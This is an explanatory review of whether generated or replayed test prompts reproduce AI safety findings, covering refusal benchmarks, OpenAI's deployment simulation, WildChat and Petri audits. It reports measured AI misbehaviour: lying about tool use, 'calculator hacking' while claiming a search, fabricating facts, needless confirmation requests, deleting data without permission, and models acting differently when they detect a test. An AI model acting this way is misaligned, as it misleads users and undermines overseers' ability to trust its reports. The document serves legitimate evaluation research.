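Generated safety prompts can rank models in much the same order as existing tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. Failure rates differ far more than rankings do, often by enough to change whether a model passes. The evidence comes from a handful of comparisons, the largest covering 24 models, and none is a full re-run test. Searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that matched the marginal distributions of a real prompt set and then checked whether published safety findings still held. Researchers built the main generated sets described here to make models fail or to tell models apart, not to match real use.

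### How models write safety prompts

Many generators start from a list of risks. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) begins with a broad subject such as self-harm. A language model divides it into categories and subcategories, which researchers review. A second model, trained on 2,576 examples from experts, adds a third, more specific level. The program then searches for published documents on each entry and records which countries and social groups they mention. A template combines these details with a type of user and a purpose, and a model writes the query.

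*The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (2026) uses a simpler template that sets the risky behaviour, emotional tone and type of request. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 40 prompts on each of four subjects, including loneliness, and the researchers kept the 20 they considered best.

The generator that Deniz and colleagues built from documented AI incidents filters its prompts much more heavily. Three small models answer each candidate prompt during generation, which shows the generator where it needs harder or more varied material. Other models then answer all 4,656 candidates, and a program selects 1,768. It favours prompts that many models fail, that differ from each other and from existing tests, and above all that divide the models. If a share p of the models respond safely to a prompt, the score for dividing them is:

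separability = p × (1 − p)

This is highest, at 0.25, when half the models fail, and zero when all of them respond alike. The method is good for ranking models, but it makes the failure rate on the final set a poor estimate of how often models fail in ordinary use.

Some researchers also describe the user. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o use Reddit posts to write questions about health and money. Professionals in those fields invented users whose vulnerability was low, medium or high, depending on factors such as debt or chronic illness. Three chatbots answered the questions without the profiles, and a model judged each answer twice, once with the profile and once without. For highly vulnerable users, the same answers scored 5 out of 7 ("safe") without the profile and 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with it.

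Adding up to five facts about the user to the prompt did not close the gap. A generated set could therefore match the wording of real questions and still miss these failures. The size of the drop is uncertain because Kempermann and colleagues did not formally check their judge against human ratings.

### Agreement with refusal tests but not with a combined score

Deniz and colleagues compared the ranking from their generated prompts with the safety ranking on aiXamine, a leaderboard they had helped build. aiXamine's safety score is the average of nine existing tests. Seven measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and two use moderation software to check its output for harmful language.

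| Existing tests | Kendall's tau with generated prompts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | −0.016 | −0.394 to 0.360 |
| Seven refusal tests | 0.670 | 0.478 to 0.841 |
| Two moderation tests | −0.121 | |

A tau of −0.016 means the two rankings agree on about half of all pairs of models, as two random rankings would. With a tau of 0.670, they agree on about five pairs in six. Spearman's rho for the refusal tests was 0.851.

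Deniz and colleagues call the problem construct mixing. A construct is the thing a test is supposed to measure, and averaging tests of different constructs can give a ranking that reflects none of them well. They describe the moderation tests as pulling against the refusal tests, but neither moderation test had a correlation that differed significantly from zero. Two tests that are merely unrelated to the generated prompts can still spoil the average if their scores vary more than the others. An invented example shows how:

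| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of seven refusal tests | 99% | 95% |
| Each of two moderation tests | 42% | 90% |
| Average of all nine | 86.3% | 93.9% |

Model A refuses more reliably than model B on all seven refusal tests, but B has the higher average because it leads by 48 points on moderation and trails by only 4 on refusal.

Something like this happened with the Qwen 3.5 models, which responded safely to 98–99% of the generated prompts but scored about 42% on one of the moderation tests. A model that scored 98% on each refusal test and 42% on both moderation tests would average 85.6%, which is Qwen3.5-27B's score on aiXamine.

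It is less clear why the moderation scores were so low. Deniz and colleagues suggest that refusals leave little text for the software to score, but a plain refusal contains nothing harmful and should pass.

### Whether the choice of tests explains the agreement

Anyone can improve a correlation by choosing which tests to drop after seeing the results. There are 36 ways to drop two of the nine tests, and the two moderation tests happened to agree least with the generated prompts, so someone who only wanted a higher correlation would have dropped the same two.

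However, refusing a request does differ from producing clean text, and researchers could have drawn that distinction in advance. Deniz and colleagues also kept a refusal test with a tau of only 0.185. If the type of test were unrelated to agreement, the two moderation tests would come last by chance one time in 36. That is modest evidence for their explanation, provided they would have grouped the tests the same way without seeing the results.

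They also tried a second leaderboard, Stanford's HELM Safety, which covered ten of their models. This is a better check because HELM's makers chose the tests. It gave a different picture:

| Existing tests | Tau with generated prompts, ten models |
|---|---|
| HELM, full average | 0.600 |
| HELM, refusal tests only | 0.511 |
| aiXamine, all nine tests | 0.467 |

For these ten models, aiXamine's mixed score agreed fairly well with the generated prompts, and narrowing HELM to its refusal tests made its agreement slightly worse. One reason is that those tests included XSTest, which lowers a model's score for refusing harmless requests and had a tau of −0.511 with the generated prompts. For two of the ten models, HELM also seems to have tested a different version from the one that answered the generated prompts.

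The choice of models also matters, because much of the apparent drop in agreement comes from one family. The five Qwen models have the five lowest scores on aiXamine but rank near the top on generated prompts, and none of the ten is a Qwen 3.5 model. Across the published ranks of all 24 models, the tau between the nine-test average and the generated prompts is −0.10. Without the five Qwen models, it rises to 0.26.

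The agreement with aiXamine's refusal tests is better supported, although the generated prompts are not fully independent of those tests. The generator drew on existing collections of red-teaming prompts as well as incident reports, so some of its material may resemble what the refusal tests contain.

Repeating the whole process gave almost the same ranking, with an average tau of about 0.93 across three runs, so the result probably didn't depend on one lucky set of prompts. The ranking could still be wrong, because a generator with a consistent bias would also produce similar rankings each time.

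Outside safety, the generated sets agreed moderately well with existing tests without any regrouping. Tau was 0.567 for false statements and 0.649 for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests).

### Pass or fail on generated prompts

Suppose a model passes if it responds safely to at least 90% of prompts. Of the 14 models for which Deniz and colleagues give both scores in their main results, 13 pass on aiXamine's combined score and six pass on the generated prompts. Those six include Qwen3.5-27B, the only model that fails on aiXamine's score, so nine of the 14 verdicts change. Some of this comes from mixing constructs, but selecting difficult prompts would lower the scores anyway.

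Changing only the judge can have as large an effect. Deniz and colleagues had two safety classifiers, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and LlamaGuard 4, judge the same responses from 20 models. The two rankings were similar, with a tau of 0.865, but the average safety rate was 75% with the first judge and 96% with the second. At a 90% limit, nine models pass with the first judge and 18 with the second. GPT-4o scored 42% with the first and 93% with the second.

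The individual rates may be unreliable. Gemma-3-27B has a safety rate of 85.5% in the main results but 13.5% in the comparison of judges, with what should be the same judge. Deniz and colleagues do not explain the difference, which puts the model in the middle of one ranking and at the bottom of the other.

Their privacy test shows how much can depend on the mix of prompts. It asks models to perform six kinds of task on documents that contain invented personal details, with each kind equally common. Two models came out almost level:

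| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks when paraphrasing a document | 56.1% | 93.4% |
| Leaks when drawing indirect inferences | 66.6% | 20.3% |
| Leaks across all six tasks | 46.1% | 47.5% |

A set of mostly paraphrasing tasks would make Claude look much safer, and one of mostly inference tasks would favour GPT-5 mini.

### Self-harm and medical advice

Rashid and colleagues tested four unnamed models on human-written queries, their own generated queries, and "generic" queries that a language model wrote without the risk categories or source documents. A response about self-harm counted as a failure if the judge considered it harmful or risky. A response about medicine counted as a failure if the model answered without giving a warning or mentioning its role.

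| Target model | Self-harm, human | Self-harm, NodeSyn | Self-harm, generic | Medical, human | Medical, NodeSyn | Medical, generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15.9% | 25.5% | 14.0% | 20.3% | 26.7% | 9.0% |
| B | 8.9% | 15.9% | 2.0% | 31.8% | 32.3% | 5.1% |
| C | 1.9% | 9.9% | 2.3% | 17.5% | 31.3% | 6.9% |
| D | 4.8% | 14.6% | 2.0% | 24.9% | 28.8% | 5.1% |

On self-harm, the human-written and NodeSyn queries put the four models in the same order. On medical advice, model C goes from the lowest failure rate on the human-written queries to the second highest on the NodeSyn queries. The NodeSyn medical rates are within six points of each other and match a set of only 288 queries, so chance could explain much of the change.

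Generic queries did worse on both subjects. On medical advice, they ranked model A worst, although it had the second-lowest failure rate on human-written queries. They also made every model look much safer on that subject than those queries did. Rashid and colleagues suggest that the generic queries contained fewer subtle or implicit requests.

The NodeSyn queries instead overstate failure rates relative to human-written queries. If the limit were a 10% failure rate on self-harm, models B, C and D would pass on human-written queries, but only C would pass on NodeSyn's. The NodeSyn rate ranges from 1.6 times the human-written rate for A to 5.1 times for C, so no single correction factor would work for every model.

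Rashid and colleagues count the higher failure rates as a success, because they wanted to find failures that other tests miss. The higher rates would count as errors in a re-run test, but only if the human-written queries were a good reference. The self-harm queries came from research on detecting suicidal posts in social media forums, where people were not writing to a chatbot.

Three guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, also judged the self-harm responses. The table shows the share of query-and-response pairs that each guard flagged as unsafe.

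| Guard model | Human-written | Generic | NodeSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.07% | 0.19% | 0.56% |
| B | 2.08% | 4.16% | 4.21% |
| C | 0.60% | 0.56% | 1.44% |

Ranked by how often they flag responses, the three guards keep the same order on all three sets. This ranking does not show which chatbot is safest or which guard is most accurate. A guard's rate can rise because the chatbots gave more unsafe responses or because the guard reacts differently to the new wording. With only three guards, two random rankings would match one time in six.

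Guard A's rate rises eightfold from human-written to NodeSyn queries, while the other two guards' rates roughly double. The eightfold rise may not be reliable, because *NodeSyn* reports guard A's rate as 0.06% in the text but 0.56% in the table.

All three guards rated far fewer responses unsafe than the main judge, which rated 16.5% of responses to the NodeSyn self-harm queries unsafe on average. Human reviewers checked 700 of the main judge's ratings across the study and found errors in 8.6%. Rashid and colleagues conclude that the guards miss subtle cases. A developer who allowed at most 5% unsafe responses would pass these models using any guard's ratings but fail them using the main judge's.

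### Scores for real support conversations

The emotional-support study mentioned earlier, *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses whole conversations instead of single prompts. It tested 49 models in short synthetic conversations, with another model playing the person who wanted support. Four language models from different families then scored 74 real conversations between people. The main judge's scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 with those of the other three.

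This result shows that the judges agree with each other on real conversations. Huang and colleagues also take it as evidence that their findings are not a quirk of the synthetic conversations, but both sides of the real conversations were human, so it doesn't show that the 49 models would keep their order with real users. The judges agreed less well with the participants, whose own ratings had a correlation of only about 0.40 with the judges' ratings.

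The human conversations are also an imperfect reference. They come from ESConv, a public collection of 1,300 chats. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) points out that the supporters were trained crowdworkers rather than professional counsellors, and that the chats are short and do not cover crisis counselling. The crowdworkers often talked about themselves, which professional counsellors are taught to avoid.

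The scores mostly measure how supportive a response is, for instance whether the model listens before giving advice. They show little about how often a model gives dangerous responses.

### How stable the existing tests are

A generated set can agree with existing tests only as well as those tests agree with each other. When Deniz and colleagues compared aiXamine with HELM on 14 models both had tested, Spearman's rho was between 0.72 and 0.84, depending on the subject. Their generated prompts had a rho of 0.851 with the refusal tests. The two comparisons cover different models, but they suggest the generated prompts did about as well as could be expected.

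Safety benchmarks often agree with each other much less than capability benchmarks do. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Capability benchmarks that claimed to measure the same thing usually ranked models similarly. Among safety benchmarks, many pairs on refusal, on bias or on detecting unsafe content had correlations near or below zero. Desai and colleagues do not take this as proof of poor design, because a word such as "bias" can cover several behaviours.

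They also found that models that do well on refusal benchmarks tend to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks. This supports the general argument about construct mixing with separate data. A score that averages the two could rank a cautious model and a permissive one as equally safe. A generated set that tested only refusal would then rank them differently, with good reason, because it measures only one of the two behaviors.

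Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the effect of the prompts from that of the scoring. They gave 13 open models the prompts from five benchmarks and scored the responses to each benchmark with all five scoring methods, which gave 25 combinations of prompts and scoring for each model. A scoring method includes both the judge and its instructions. Each model answered each prompt only once, so differences between scoring methods could not come from differences in the responses.

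For eight of the 13 models, changing the scoring method moved the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points across scoring methods and 9.9 across prompt sets. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the pattern suggestive. The most extreme case was a benchmark called ForbiddenQuestions, whose own scoring method marked 97% of responses as unsafe. The other four methods marked between 12% and 45% as unsafe for the same prompts.

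Rankings were more stable at the top and bottom than in the middle. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, while a model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions, depending on the prompts and the scoring. This fits the earlier finding in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* that rewording the judge's instructions mostly reorders middle-ranked models. Rewording there also changed the measured rate of harmful responses on copyright by up to 39.6 percentage points.

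Agreement also depends on the type of harm. The average correlation between different benchmarks' rankings was 0.84 for fraud but 0.29 for privacy. A benchmark's privacy ranking was closer to its own rankings on other harms, with an average correlation of 0.69, than to other benchmarks' privacy rankings. A generated privacy set might therefore agree closely with one existing benchmark and hardly at all with another.

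Similar scoring can also make two benchmarks agree more than their subject matter would justify. Desai and colleagues tested whether agreement between benchmarks depended more on subject or format. When they divided formats by whether a language model acted as judge, a shared format strongly predicted agreement, but a shared subject did not. When they divided formats more finely, a shared subject also predicted agreement, but about half as strongly as a shared format. If an evaluator uses the same judge for the generated and the reference prompts, some of the agreement between the two rankings may therefore come from the judge.

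## Checking stand-in conversations against real deployment traffic

Most of the comparisons so far are between generated tests and other tests. In June 2026, OpenAI published two studies that compare a stand-in with real use, which it can do because it has records of how people use its models. The comparison with real use makes these studies the closest AI counterpart to the health re-runs.

Unlike synthetic patients, which a generator invents, these stand-in conversations contain messages written by real people. Williams and colleagues used conversations with an older model to predict how a new one would behave. Sheahan and Carroll used public conversations from 2023 and 2024. In both studies, the model under test writes a new last reply, and the rest of the conversation is unchanged. The results therefore show how well real prompts from another time or place predict failures. A generator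 that imitated those prompts would probably predict failures no better, and might add errors of its own.

### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. To forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave in ChatGPT, they used conversations that people had held with an earlier model, GPT-5.2:

1. They picked user messages at random, kept each conversation up to that message and deleted the rest.
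2. GPT-5.4 wrote the next reply, in conditions as close to ChatGPT's as they could manage.
3. An automated audit searched the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed yet.
4. A judge, GPT-5 Thinking, checked the replies for 20 listed kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine concern misleading the user, for example by lying about the use of a tool. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
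5. After the release, the same judge applied the same instructions to GPT-5.4's replies to real users.

If 25 of 100,000 regenerated replies are hateful, the forecast is 25 per 100,000, which the researchers later compare with the rate in real use.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues excluded business customers, users who do not share their data for model improvement, and conversations with attached files, so the "real" rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic. The rates also depend on the judge. If it misses the same failures before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate even though both are too low.

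### Predicting whether failures become more common

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of failure will become more or less common with the new model. Williams and colleagues compared their method with a set of hard prompts that OpenAI uses in its safety reports. These are real prompts too, but OpenAI selected them because they had made earlier models misbehave.

The table shows four kinds of content as GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2. The real and simulated rates are per 100,000 replies.

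| | Real rate | Simulated rate | Failures on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.8 → 39.0 | 14.3 → 25.1 | 2.1% → 5.7% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 → 15.9 | 26.2 → 15.9 | 2.1% → 2.9% |
| Extremism | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0% → 0% |
| Sexual content | 88.7 → 110.2 | 100.3 → 92.1 | 3.9% → 6.7% |

Both methods predicted the rise for hate, but only the simulation predicted the fall for violent wrongdoing. Selecting hard prompts can also greatly distort a failure rate. GPT-5.4 failed on 5.7% of the hard prompts about hate, about 146 times its rate in real use.

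The researchers could compare the two methods on 27 changes in rates across three changes of model. Thirteen were large, meaning the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of the 13, and the hard prompts got it right for seven.

Three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremism. No model failed on any of those prompts, so the results were ties that predicted no direction, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as wrong. That is fair to a developer who needs an answer, but it understates how often the hard prompts were right when they did predict a direction. Without the three ties, the simulation scores nine out of ten and the hard prompts score seven out of ten.

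The advantage also disappears for small changes. Among the other 14, the simulation was right eight times and the hard prompts nine times, about as often as guessing would be. This fits the earlier arithmetic on rankings, in which models with similar failure rates change places first.

### Forecasting the rates themselves

Williams and colleagues compared predicted and real rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in each of three releases, which gave 60 forecasts. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 10 counts as much as a rise from 10 to 100. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the research, reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

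Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so even a simple prediction can correlate highly with the real rates. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation calculated from the published GPT-5.4 figures is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2.

Williams and colleagues tested the two forecasts against each other more formally. Their score measures how surprising the real number of failures would be if the forecast were correct. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better than that of the no-change assumption (p = 0.66). These five show why, again in failures per 100,000 replies:

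| | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, whereas assuming no change would have missed it. But the simulation also predicted a large fall in fabricated facts, and their rate rose. The score gives most weight to common failures, so the simulation's gain on lying about tools and its loss on fabricated facts nearly cancel out. Most of the remaining shortfall comes from calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation's forecast for calculator hacking was 21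 times too low, which was worse than assuming no change.

The simulation had a smaller error than the no-change assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only three of the other nine. OpenAI stresses the result for large changes because those matter most when deciding whether to release a model. But nobody knows before the release which rates will change. Selecting the large changes afterwards also favours the simulation, because it guarantees that the no-change assumption was wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every case.

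The results are similar when failure rates are judged against a threshold. If a developer set a limit of 20 failures per 100,000 for each of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 would give the right verdict on 16 of them, and the GPT-5.2 rates would give the right verdict on 15. Three of the simulation's four errors would be false passes: calculator hacking, emotional reliance, and claims to have had experiences in the physical world. At a limit of 50, only the verdict on harassment would be wrong.

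### How blind the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before seeing the outcomes, which was rare among the health re-runs. They filed a first version on 6 March 2026, before the model came out. They then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team saw the results. Their forecasts for the earlier releases were retrospective.

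After seeing the results, the team found two mistakes in the figures it was comparing against. Correcting each one made the simulation look worse. The table gives p-values for the claim that the simulation's forecasts were better. Smaller values are stronger evidence for that claim.

| Version | Against no change | Against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
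| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The researchers estimated rates from the hard prompts by fitting a line for each kind of content to the results of three earlier models. Three points are very few, and the estimates were sometimes far off. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the hard prompts about non-violent crime, so the estimate was 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. Williams and colleagues advise against treating their method's advantage over the hard prompts as confirmed, because they corrected that comparison after seeing the outcomes.

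### Splitting the error in two

A forecast can go wrong because people hold different conversations with the new model, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. A web search, for instance, may return different results during the replay. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations that people had held with GPT-5.4 itself. That gave three rates for each kind of misbehaviour:

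- **A:** GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, which is the forecast
- **B:** GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations
- **C:** GPT-5.4 in real use

The gap between A and B comes from the change in conversations, since the model and the replay conditions are the same. The gap between B and C comes from the replay, since the model and the source of the conversations are the same. The two errors multiply:

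C ÷ A = (B ÷ A) × (C ÷ B)

The two errors can also cancel. If using older conversations doubled a rate and replaying them halved it, the forecast would exactly match the real rate despite both errors.

The comparison of B with C is most like a health re-run because the researchers already know the real result for a particular set of conversations and check whether the stand-in reproduces it.

The replay caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues estimate that no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5 if the replay had been perfect. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the replay must account for a factor of at least eight. They suspect the main cause was software that differed from ChatGPT's, which they have since changed.

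The change in conversations distorted the results less than the researchers expected, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use old conversations. The results are less reassuring for synthetic prompts, because small differences in the surrounding software still made one failure almost disappear, even though everything up to the last reply was real. An evaluator could therefore match the mix of prompts perfectly and still get the same kind of error.

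The mix of conversations still matters. Rates also changed from week to week while the same model was in use, and for a typical kind of misbehaviour they varied more within a release than between consecutive releases. Changes to ChatGPT's hidden instructions may explain part of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations, although they sampled from a longer period themselves.

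OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report from July, gives newer figures for the replay error. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Most of the errors for disallowed content could be chance, but several of those for misaligned behaviour were too large for that. OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5 before its release, but could not check them fairly because it had changed the simulation in the meantime. The evidence from blind forecasts therefore comes mainly from GPT-5.4.

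### When part of the conversation is synthetic

Replay is harder for AI agents that write software. An agent may run hundreds of commands that depend on files and online services that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the results of the commands. These tests resemble partially synthetic health data, which replace only some of the real values. The researchers used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. To check realism, they showed a model, the judge, one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. At first, the judge chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could also consult the original session, a copy of the code, past command results and read-only versions of online services, the rate rose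 to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

That tests fidelity, but the health data showed that realistic records can still give wrong results. The researchers therefore also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions and found rates of misaligned behaviour close to the real ones. For the later GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted more serious overreach, such as deleting data without permission, than for GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports an increase of similar size in monitored staff use.

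OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same method to rank two models. On 54,218 coding tasks, the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulated sessions were less convincing this time, passing as real in 42.6% of comparisons. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI treats the result as a signal about risk inside the company, since outside customers use the models differently.

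### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside evaluators cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tested whether WildChat, a public collection of chats, could take their place. Volunteers held the WildChat conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024, in return for free access.

Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of the conversations and had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, write new final replies. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. They then compared the results with each model's rates in real use, which they estimated from roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model.

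For each kind of misbehaviour, they ranked the five models by their failure rates on WildChat and again by their real rates. The average rank correlation was 0.57. With five models, swapping the first and third gives a correlation of 0.6 and reverses three of the ten pairs. Williams and colleagues made a similar comparison of three GPT-5 models and found that WildChat results identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. Both results are better than chance, but a buyer who relied on WildChat to choose between two models would often choose wrongly.

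WildChat was better at showing which kinds of failure are common and which are rare. Across all models and kinds of misbehaviour, 95% of its predictions were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. For the three GPT-5 models, its predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT conversations.

Testing on WildChat also reproduced a failure that did not exist when people wrote the prompts. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, which did it about as often on WildChat as in real use. Some of the old conversations evidently contain requests that trigger it.

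Errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll link to agents, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work, than for the others. A few extreme misses probably inflate that figure, because in another of their calculations the average error was only 3.6 times across all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, six of which are in the agentic group. People in 2023 rarely asked chatbots to carry out long tasks with tools, so WildChat contains few conversations in which these failures could occur.

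Developers usually hide a model's full reasoning, which is another obstacle for outside evaluators. When the judge could not see the reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled. A judge can see that an answer is wrong, but often needs the reasoning to tell whether the model knew it was wrong.

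### What an elevenfold error does to a verdict

Suppose a regulator allows 50 failures per 100,000 replies, and an outside evaluator has only WildChat. The table applies the factor of 11 in both directions.

| Failures per 100,000 on WildChat | Likely range in real use | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 to 44 | Pass |
| 20 | 1.8 to 219 | Unclear |
| 200 | 18 to 2,193 | Unclear |
| 600 | 55 to 6,579 | Fail |

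A model with 20 failures could have a real rate four times the limit, even though it appears well below it. The evaluator can be fairly confident of a pass only when the rate is below about 4.6 per 100,000, and of a fail only when it is above about 550. In real use, 18 of GPT-5.4's 20 failure rates lie between those two values. If its WildChat rates were similar, the test would settle almost none of the verdicts.

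The elevenfold range is deliberately cautious, since most errors are smaller. Using the average error, a factor of 2.44, would shrink the unclear zone to between about 20 and 122. Still, one prediction in 20 falls outside the elevenfold range, so an evaluator checking 19 kinds of misbehaviour can expect about one such miss for each model.

As with the generated capability tests, an error that was the same for every model would not change their ranking. If WildChat made every rate 11 times too high, an evaluator could correct the rates by dividing them by 11, but only a developer with the private data would know the factor.

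### Agreement with a test that generates its scenarios

Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with Petri, an Anthropic tool that does generate its test material. *Alignment is not solved* (2026), an essay by Anthropic researcher Leike, describes this kind of automated audit. One model receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or a system facing shutdown, and tries to get the target model to misbehave. A separate model then judges the conversation. Leike calls the method very imperfect but the best overall measure of alignment so far.

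Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts. GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without a fixed list of failures. A chart in Leike's essay includes Petri scores for 11 of the models.

The rankings from the generated test and the real prompts agreed very closely, with a correlation of 0.973 and the same order for 53 of 55 pairs of models. If no models were tied, one model must have moved two places and two others one place each, while the remaining eight stayed where they were.

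The agreement is only about order. The comparison does not show whether Petri would give the right failure rates or put models on the right side of a limit.

The choice of models probably made agreement between the two tests easier. Leike reports that models from several developers became much better aligned during 2025, and Sheahan and Carroll found a similar trend over time on WildChat. If newer models do better on both tests, ordering them by release date would reproduce part of the ranking. Sheahan and Carroll also used release dates to identify the models behind unlabeled points on the Petri chart. A harder test would compare models released at about the same time.

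The result also doesn't show that either test matches real use, because two stand-ins can agree closely with each other and less well with real traffic. For individual kinds of misbehaviour, rankings of five OpenAI models based on WildChat had an average correlation of only 0.57 with those from real traffic. That figure is not directly comparable with the one from the Petri comparison, because the Petri comparison covered more varied models and combined all failures into one score.

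Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement. WildChat may measure a general tendency to behave safely, which also governs how a model acts in Petri's high-stakes scenarios. In that case, ordinary conversations could give early warning of much more serious problems. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend mostly on everyday failures, such as inventing facts or complying too readily. The two tests would then agree because they measure the same failures, and their agreement would provide little evidence about whether a model deceives people or resists oversight.

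They do not know which explanation is right. Existing safety benchmarks produce widely different rankings, which is some evidence against a strong general tendency, because such a tendency should have made the rankings more alike. Evaluators could split Petri's score into separate scores for everyday failures and high-stakes behaviour, then compare each with WildChat. If only the everyday score agreed with WildChat, the second explanation would be the better one.

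Sheahan and Carroll note that GPT-5.4, the judge, may favor other OpenAI models because they follow the same policies. When they repeated the grading with o3 as the judge, only five of 105 pairs changed order. This shows that the ranking does not depend on one particular judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias.

The agreement with Petri is better evidence against a large bias. Petri comes from a competitor, so if GPT-5.4 had moved OpenAI's models up several places, the two rankings should have differed more than they did. A small bias could still decide the order of two similar models. Grading the same replies with another developer's model would help reveal it.

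## Where the comparison with health data breaks down

Some of the reasons the re-run test suits health data do not apply to test prompts. Evaluators can design around some of these differences, but others limit which findings the test can support.

### A prompt has no outcome until a model answers

A synthetic patient record includes its outcome. The generator in the heart attack study decided both whether a synthetic person had hypertension and whether that person had a heart attack. A synthetic prompt has no outcome until a target model answers it and a judge rates the response. Both cases fit the same formula:

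p(features, outcome) = p(features) × p(outcome given features)

The generator supplies both terms on the right for health data but only the first for prompts, where the target model and the judge supply the second.

This partly helps the evaluator. The health generator weakened the link between hypertension and heart attacks, but a prompt generator cannot weaken the link between a prompt and a model's response, because the real model produces the response. However, that link differs for each new model. Parity on past models shows that the prompts covered those models' weaknesses, but the next model may have different ones.

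Calculator hacking, the misuse of a web browser to do arithmetic, first appeared in GPT-5.1. Suppose an evaluator had checked a synthetic set on the previous model, GPT-5, and the set contained no arithmetic requests. Neither the real nor the synthetic prompts would have produced calculator hacking, so the set would have passed the check. It would then have missed the problem in GPT-5.1.

Evaluators can look for this weakness by building the set with some models and checking it on others. This check has already exposed a bad substitute for SWE-bench, built by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did well only on the models that DeepSeek-V4-Pro could see. Holding out the newest models makes sense because evaluators will use the set on models that do not exist yet.

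No held-out model can reveal a kind of failure that has never occurred. Williams and colleagues know of only one significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT across three changes of model, so new kinds of failure may be uncommon between similar models. They caution that their results provide little evidence about what would happen if models' capabilities changed abruptly.

### Models can recognise a test

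People in a medical study may behave differently because researchers are watching them. That effect is already in the real records and carries over to a synthetic copy. A model, however, responds to the synthetic prompt itself, and may detect that it is a test and behave differently.

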